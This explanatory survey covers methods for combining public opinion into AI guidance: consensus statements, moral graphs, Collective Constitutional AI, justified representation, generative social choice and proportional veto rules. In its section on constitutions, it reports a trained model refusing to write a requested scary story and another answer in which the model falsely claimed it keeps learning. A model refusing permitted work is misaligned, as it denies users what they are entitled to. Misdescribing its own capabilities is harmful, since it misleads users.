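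Some critics question whether agreement should be the aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an argument by Volpe (2025) that optimising for consensus may conflict with the free exchange of reasons that Habermas had in mind. It also cites Palomo Hernández (2025), who argues that the optimisation target, the training data and the method of combining opinions each build in a view of what deliberation is for. Choosing the Schulze method to combine opinions is an example.

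In 2026, Tessler and colleagues warned that optimising for endorsement in much larger groups might produce short, bland statements. They suggested dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then combining the results within clusters of ten tables and finally across the ten clusters. This would make the process easier to inspect, but it could weaken the link between the result and the participants. If every stage simply followed its majority, six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 of the 1,000, could determine the outcome. A final vote by all 1,000 would show whether the result lacked majority support.

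### Judging the process fair

In the moral graph, each card describes a value. Participants compare two cards in a given context, and the graph links the first card to the second if they consider the second wiser. For example, when a teenager asks for advice, they might judge that helping her think through her reasons is wiser than giving her a rule. The values that people judge wisest would guide the AI's answer in that context.

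Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans and three divisive questions, including how an AI should respond to someone seeking advice about abortion. 89% of participants thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value was not ranked wisest, and about the same share felt well represented by the process.

These ratings measure whether participants, including those whose values lost, accept the procedure, which the Polis and Remesh figures don't measure. Someone can think a vote was fair and still disagree with the result, so the 89% does not mean that 89% of participants hold the winning values.

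It is also an overall rate, so in the example with groups of 70 and 30 people, approval in the smaller group could be as low as 63%.

Voting on pairs of values can also fail to produce a winner. Suppose a third of participants rank three values A, B, C from wisest to least wise, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds then rank A above B, two-thirds rank B above C, and two-thirds rank C above A. Deciding which value the AI should follow would require a further rule.

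### From an approved text to a model's answers

Even unanimous approval of a text would not show that people approve of how a model applies it. Collective Constitutional AI is the clearest example of this gap, because the researchers trained a model on the approved statements and published some of its answers.

Before training began, the researchers merged similar statements and rewrote them as 75 instructions for comparing two possible responses. For instance, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". A person could agree with the original statement but not always want the most respectful response, especially if another response is clearer.

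Nobody voted on the rewritten principles or on the constitution as a whole. Even if 85% of participants had approved each of the 75 principles, possibly no one would have approved all of them. Konya and colleagues avoided this problem by holding a vote on the finished policy.

The principles can also conflict. One is to choose the most courteous response, and another is to prefer responses that go along with the conversation "without filter". Huang and colleagues did not ask participants which should take priority and left those trade-offs to the model. Two people who approved both principles might want opposite answers to the same question.

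Another principle was to choose the response that is "least scary". When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public constitution refused, while a comparison model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote one. Participants who did not want an AI to frighten people may still have wanted it to write a horror story on request. The researchers had looked for prompts to which the two models would respond differently, so this example doesn't show how often such refusals happened. Other principles may also have contributed to the refusal.

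In another answer, a principle led the model to mislead. The public constitution favours responses that show "learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the model said that it was continuously learning and became smarter with more data. The comparison model correctly said that it did not change in response to new information. Participants had also approved honesty, but nobody had asked them about an answer that sounded eager to improve but was misleading.

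In the overall tests, the publicly trained model showed less social bias than the comparison model in all nine categories and performed about equally well in language and mathematics. But its answers to opinion polls matched those of every US political group less closely, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. Participants may have wanted this, since they had approved several principles about impartiality, but only they could confirm it.

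None of these tests directly measured whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet studied how far models trained in this way follow a specific principle, and tested this. The models in that study followed principles about what to avoid better than principles about what to do. If this is true of other models, it would matter for the public constitution, because more than half of its principles describe behaviour to encourage.

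The Remesh policies leave a similar gap, although participants approved their final wording. Under the medical policy, an AI should ask about an emergency when the situation is unclear, and answer general questions with scientific information. Two supporters could disagree about which clause covers a user who mentions mild chest pain. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that policies often need tighter language, clearer definitions and careful handling of unusual cases before they can be used directly.

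Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue for treating such results as guidance rather than binding decisions, because a population has no single will independent of the method used to find it. Another reason for caution is that developers applying the results must make many decisions that the vote did not cover.

A convener can test some of those decisions by showing participants the model's answers. Huang and colleagues suggest giving people examples of model behaviour and having them judge particular cases. The convener could then calculate each group's approval of each answer, as for a statement. If 90% of both groups approved the principle about scariness but only 30% of one group approved of the model refusing the story, the convener should not present the principle's score as support for the refusal. The developer would have to repeat the test for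 each new model, because a different model might apply the same principle differently.

The problem also arises when an AI system takes part on someone's behalf. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate for people, because deliberation with an AI mediator still requires participants to read, write and return as the discussion develops. A person might approve a summary of their views but reject a vote that the representative cast based on that summary. To report the vote as the person's own, the convener would have to show them the statement and ask whether they agree with the vote.

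## Does agreement across groups amount to fair representation?

A list of statements can win approval in every group and still leave out what each group cares about most. Suppose the convener of the example consultation can include only four statements about housing. Four general ones, such as "Housing should be affordable", each have 90% approval in both groups. The larger group cares most about statement A, the 3% cap on rent increases. All 30 people in the smaller group care most about statement X, which would let landlords pass on the full cost of repairs. Nobody in the larger group approves X.

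The general statements score higher than A and X on all three measures, with 90% overall approval, a minimum group approval of 90% and a product of group approvals of 0.81. X has 30% overall approval and scores zero on both group measures. A list of the four general statements would accurately describe what the groups share but omit their disagreement about rents.

Revel and Pénigaud point out that bridging methods treat a statement as representative if otherwise dissimilar people endorse it, which is one idea of what "representative" means. They also hold that citizens should recognise themselves in any description of the public. A member of the smaller group could approve all four general statements and not find her main concern among them. Social choice theorists therefore judge the list as a whole by asking whether any large group has reason to object to it.

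### Justified representation

A list of k statements satisfies justified representation if, in every group of at least n/k people who all approve the same statement, at least one person approves something on the list. Here n is the total number of people.

Under this condition, any set of people counts as a group if it is large enough and its members all approve the same statement, so the convener doesn't have to name groups or find them with software.

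With 100 people and four places, a group needs 25 members to have a claim. If participants had submitted several statements approved by the same 68 people who approve A, a list of four such statements would fail, because 27 people in the smaller group approve X and nothing on the list.

Replacing one of the four with B fixes this. Suppose B's approvers include the 3 people in the smaller group who approve A and the 5 people in the larger group who don't. Then 12 people, all in the smaller group, still approve nothing on the list. They are too few to have a claim to representation, even if they agree with one another about everything. The convener would have to publish at least nine statements for a group of 12 to be large enough.

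The condition is also weak because a group loses its claim as soon as one member approves any statement on the list. It doesn't rule out a list of general statements either. If 90 of 100 participants approve a statement, at most 10 people approve nothing on a list that includes it, so any such list meets the condition.

### The balanced version

One popular statement can satisfy most people's claims to representation, which leaves the other places on the list open to any statement. Suppose a list has one statement like A and three like X, which only the smaller group of 30 people approves. Only 5 people approve none of the four statements, so the list meets the condition, even though the smaller group gets three of the four places.

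Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, proposed balanced justified representation to rule out such lists. A list satisfies it if the convener can assign each person to one statement on the list, dividing people as evenly as possible, without leaving any group of at least n/k people who all approve the same statement but are each assigned to one they don't approve.

In the example, each statement is assigned 25 people. At most 25 of A's 65 supporters in the larger group can be assigned to the one statement like A, which leaves at least 40 assigned to statements like X. Those 40 could all object that another statement like A would represent them better, so the list fails.

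| List of four | Total approvals | People who approve nothing | Justified representation | Balanced version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four like A | **272** | 32 | Fails | Fails |
| Three like A, and B | 264 | 12 | Passes | Passes |
| Two like A, B and X | 226 | **0** | Passes | Passes |
| One like A, three like X | 158 | 5 | Passes | Fails |

A convener who chose the most approved statements would get the only list in the table that fails both tests. Everyone approves at least one statement in the third list.

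The balanced version becomes more demanding when people rate statements instead of approving or disapproving. Fish and colleagues asked how well a statement captured a person's view, on a scale from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). A large enough group can then object if all its members would give some statement at least a certain rating, and all of them rate their assigned statements below that rating. Suppose everyone gives the four general statements a 3, and the 30 people in the smaller group give X a 6. The list of general statements now fails, because everyone in that group rates X higher than their assigned statement.

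Other conditions add up each person's ratings across the list, which can favour vague statements. Fish and colleagues give an example with two people and a list with room for two statements. Each person has a specific statement that they rate 3 and the other person rates 0, and both people rate each of two vague statements 2. Each person's ratings total 4 for the vague pair and 3 for the specific pair, so a condition based on totals favours the vague pair. The balanced version entitles each person to one statement that captures their view well, so it requires the specific pair.

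### Choosing a list when most votes are missing

In the Taiwanese consultation on Uber, people submitted 197 statements, and the average participant voted on about 5% of them. Halpern, Kehne and colleagues studied whether a convener can still find a representative list of statements when most votes are missing (*Representation with Incomplete Votes*, 2022).

The convener needs to know which statements the same people approve, as well as how many people approve each one. Suppose the list has room for two statements, half the participants approve only statement 1, and the other half approve only statements 2 and 3. All three have 50% approval. The list must include statement 1, or half the participants will have no statement they approve. But if nobody votes on more than one of the three, the convener can't distinguish them by their votes, and choosing two at random will leave out statement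 1 a third of the time.

Halpern and colleagues prove that fixing in advance which statements to show people can require an impractical number of participants. For some list lengths, that number grows at least as fast as the 11th power of the number of statements. At that rate, doubling the number of statements would require about 2,000 times as many people.

They solve this by choosing what to show each new participant based on the votes so far. The method scores a list by proportional approval voting, in which each person adds 1 for the first statement they approve, ½ for the second, ⅓ for the third, and so on. A new statement therefore adds most when its supporters approve few of the others on the list. The four lists in the table above score 142, 155, 156 and 121, from top to bottom.

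The method starts with any list and shows new participants the statements on it along with some alternatives. When the votes suggest that replacing a statement with an alternative would raise the score, it makes the swap. The number of participants needed grows only slightly faster than the total number of statements, but it rises steeply with the length of the list.

The researchers tested this on 13 Polis datasets, choosing lists of 5, 7 and 10 statements. They used software to fill in the missing votes, then gave their method only 20 votes per person. They also removed every statement that more than 60% approved, because these make representation too easy. Their measure certifies that a list meets a stronger condition, under which larger groups that agree on several statements have a claim to more than one place on the list.

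Lists of the most approved statements failed to meet this certificate in 38% of cases, even with access to all the votes, while the adaptive method met it in 83%. A list without the certificate may still be representative, so the 38% may overstate how often these lists are unrepresentative. They also did well in most of the datasets.

The contrast was clearer in votes from two Reddit forums, one for general US politics and one for conservatives. About a quarter of the 608 voters approved at most one of the ten most popular comments. With a list chosen for representation using the complete votes, fewer than a tenth approved at most one. However, about 40% approved seven or more comments on that list, compared with about 60% for the most popular comments.

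### Writing a statement for each part of the population

A selection rule can choose only from the statements people have submitted, and perhaps none of them suits a particular group. Fish and colleagues use a language model to write new statements, an approach they call generative social choice.

To produce a list of five statements from 100 people, their process first looks for a statement that some group of 20 would all rate highly. For each statement, it takes the 20 people who would rate it highest and finds the lowest rating among them, then chooses the statement for which that lowest rating is highest. It sets those 20 people aside and repeats the search with the remaining people until it has five statements.

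If the model could write the best possible statement and predict every rating correctly, this process would always meet the balanced condition. Suppose 20 people would all have rated some other statement at least 5, but all rate their own below 5. When the process set aside the first of them, all 20 were still available, so it could have chosen the statement they prefer, with a lowest rating of at least 5. The statement it chose must therefore have been rated at least 5 by everyone it set aside in that round. That includes one of the 20, which contradicts the assumption that they all rate their own statement below 5.

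Real models fall short of this. When the researchers tested GPT-4o, its predictions of how people would rate a statement were off by an average of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale. It put pairs of ratings in the right order 86.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A follow-up paper, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), proves that an approximate guarantee still holds when the model makes limited errors. It also allows statements to have different costs within a total budget.

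A later version of the original paper reports an August 2024 trial on abortion policy. One hundred US residents, chosen to match the population by gender and 2020 voting, described their views at length. The process produced three clearly pro-choice statements, one clearly pro-life statement, and one that expressed both discomfort with abortion and support for legal access in cases of special hardship.

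A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements. The researchers assigned 20 people to each statement, choosing the assignment with the highest average rating. They did the same for five statements that GPT-4o had written from a single prompt.

| Rating of the assigned statement | Generative social choice | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "Exceptionally" | 54 | 50 |
| "Excellently" | 30 | 28 |
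| Below "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Average, from 0 to 6 | 5.31 | 5.15 |

Having 84 people in the top two categories is good evidence that five statements can capture most views on a divisive subject. The trial is weaker evidence for the value of the special process, because the single prompt reached 78, and a difference of six people in 100 could be chance. The trial also didn't compare the process's list with one chosen by minimum group approval or the Polis score.

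Fish and colleagues then looked for groups with grounds to object to either list. In such a group, every member gave the same statement on the other list a certain rating or higher, and rated their own assigned statement below it. The largest group that could object to Fish and colleagues' own list had 5 members, and the largest for the single-prompt list had 9. A valid objection would need 20. But they searched only the statements on the two lists, so a larger group might have had grounds to object based on a statement on neither. They suggest that before a convener adopts a list for real use, participants should vote on it alongside one another's statements. The convener would then adopt the list only if none of those statements gave a large enough group grounds to object.

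These high ratings do not mean that people agreed with one another, since the list represents the public partly by including positions that many people reject. Publishing the five statements as "shared values" would therefore be false, though "the main views on abortion" would be a fair description.

### Combining representation with other scores

A convener may want a list of statements that leaves no large group out and contains as much common ground as possible. Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, combined justified representation with other scores, such as engagement or bridging. Such methods first add statements until no large group is left out, then fill the remaining places with the highest-scoring ones.

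According to Hafid and colleagues, Revel and colleagues found that meeting this condition reduced engagement only slightly in practice. When they selected eight comments, one or two were typically enough to meet it. That explains the small reduction, but it also means the condition didn't influence the choice of the other six or seven comments.

Hafid and colleagues compared a wider range of rules on six Remesh questions about protest, each with between 105 and 307 participants. Four questions were easy, meaning that five randomly chosen answers left fewer than 5% of people without one they approved. The other two were contested, and five random answers left out more than 20%. Besides representation, they measured the highest minimum group approval of any answer on the list, how well the list covered the range of answers, and how much it repeated itself.

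They also proposed a rule that adds a preference for variety to balanced justified representation. No rule came first on every criterion:

| What the convener wants | Rule that did best on the contested questions |
|---|---|
| Few people with nothing they approve | The new rule, usually, for lists of two or three answers |
| An answer that every political group accepts | Minimum group approval |
| Coverage of the full range of answers | A rule that seeks variety alone, usually |
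| Little repetition | A rule that seeks variety alone |

Some of these wins were inevitable, since ranking answers by minimum group approval must find the one with the highest minimum. The rules' results on criteria they were not designed for are more useful. On somewhat longer lists, for example, selecting only for variety sometimes left out fewer people than either version of justified representation, although it guarantees nothing to any group.

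The results on repetition need some caution because the researchers treated two answers as near-duplicates if at most 80% of people voted differently on them. Taken literally, this definition would include many pairs that divide people quite differently.

Hafid and colleagues ran their second test on 174 groups of five people in the UK. When only one opinion could be chosen, choosing the most approved one worked best. This has to be true, because the opinion with the most approvers leaves the fewest people without an opinion they approve of, although Hafid and colleagues call the result unexpected. When two or more opinions could be chosen, choosing the most approved ones left more people out than the other rules did.

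### A veto in proportion to size

Rules based on justified representation can put A and X on the same list. Such a list works for a report on what people think, but not if the city must adopt all of it as housing policy, because capping rents conflicts with letting landlords pass on every repair cost.

*Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Aziz, Guo and Lederer, 2026) compares a buffet with a code of conduct. At a buffet, each guest needs something they like and can ignore the rest. Members of a university department must obey every rule in its code, so having few rules they strongly oppose may matter more to them. The paper treats joint statements like codes of conduct, and warns that giving every group its favourites could make such a statement contradict itself.

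The economist Hervé Moulin proposed a principle for this kind of case in 1981, originally for choosing a single option. Each group of voters can strike out options in proportion to its size. Its number of strikes is the largest whole number less than its share of the voters times the number of options. A group can block an option if its strikes could leave only options that all its members prefer to that one. Moulin proved that there is always at least one option no group can block.

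Suppose the housing consultation must choose one of 11 drafts. Everyone in the larger group ranks the drafts from 1 (best) to 11 (worst), and everyone in the smaller group ranks them in the opposite order. The smaller group's share is 30% of 11, or 3.3, which gives it three strikes, and the larger group's share is 7.7, which gives it seven. The smaller group strikes drafts 1 to 3, the larger group strikes drafts 5 to 11, and draft 4 remains.

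| Rule | Winning draft |
|---|---|
| Majority rule | 1 |
| Proportional veto | 4 |
| Best for the least satisfied person | 6 |

The proportional veto therefore gives the smaller group some influence without treating it as equal to a group more than twice its size. It also answers much of the objection that a tiny group could block everything, because a group of five would have no strikes here. Nobody has to identify the groups, since any voters with similar preferences can use their combined veto power.

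A convener can find an option that no group can block by giving everyone equal veto power and having them use it against whichever remaining option they like least. *SerialVeto* and *SimultaneousVeto* both work this way, and *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (2026) notes that both always choose such an option.

These rules need rankings, but Polis collects only agree, disagree and pass votes. Turning approvals into rankings by breaking ties arbitrarily can give very bad results. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong, 2025) gives an example with three voters and four options, where each voter approves two options and nobody approves the fourth. Some ways of breaking the ties leave the fourth option as the only one that nobody can block.

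They propose a version for approval votes that protects people who accept many options. If everyone in a group approves at least a share s of the options, and the group makes up more than 1 − s of the voters, then at least one member must approve the winner. Suppose each of the 30 people in the smaller group approves at least three-quarters of the drafts. The guarantee then covers them, because it applies to groups larger than 25% of the voters. Choosing the most approved draft would guarantee this only to groups larger than 1/(1 + s) of the voters, or 57% in this example.

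Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong show that one scoring rule achieves the best possible guarantee for every value of s. The rule gives more weight to voters who approve more options. They hope this will encourage people to look beyond their own favourite, but it could also reward people for approving drafts they expect to lose. The guarantee is modest, since 29 of the 30 people could still disapprove of the winner.

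Aziz and colleagues extend Moulin's principle to lists. For example, if a list has room for two of five statements, a majority that prefers two of the statements to two others can block any list that contains both of the others. One way to meet this condition is to reverse everyone's ranking, use the single transferable vote to elect the statements to leave out, and publish the rest. Conveners could try this when participants rank a shortlist, as the Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders did.

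### Can a single decision be shared out?

A defender of majority rule can reply that proportionality makes sense for seats in a parliament but not for a single decision. A minority with 30% of the voters can get 30% of the seats, but a yes-or-no decision can't be divided between groups.

For one yes/no question taken alone, this reply is right. Justified representation requires almost nothing when there is only one place to fill, because a group then needs n/1 members, which is everybody. The proportional veto doesn't help the smaller group either. With two options, that group's share is 0.6 of an option, which is too little for a strike, while any group larger than half gets one. The proportional veto therefore gives the same result as majority rule.

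However, many decisions that look like yes-or-no questions have more than two possible answers. A city can set a rent cap at 3%, 5% or 8%, exempt new buildings, or let landlords pass on part of a repair bill. Under the proportional veto, the smaller group can first strike out an option when there are four to choose from. With 11 drafts, its vetoes move the result from draft 1 to draft 4.

This makes the choice of drafts very important. If the larger group submitted ten near-copies of draft 1, there would be 21 drafts, and the smaller group's six strikes would be too few to remove all 11 versions of draft 1, so one of them would win. A convener using this method would therefore have to merge near-copies before the vote, especially when a language model can write hundreds of drafts.

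When a city can't divide a single decision between groups, it can also divide up several decisions. If it must settle rents, repairs, parking and building heights, a group with 30% of the population could reasonably expect to get its way on about one of the four. This would help a minority that otherwise loses every vote. But the city would have to treat the four decisions as a package, and people would have to agree that the decisions matter roughly equally, because a group that cares mainly about rents may gain little from getting its way on parking.

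The reply is much weaker when a consultation only reports values, because the convener doesn't have to choose between A and X. The convener can include both in the report, with the approval rate in each group, and state plainly that they conflict. If a city or company later has to act on one of them, it will also need a decision rule, because a representative list doesn't determine which one to choose.
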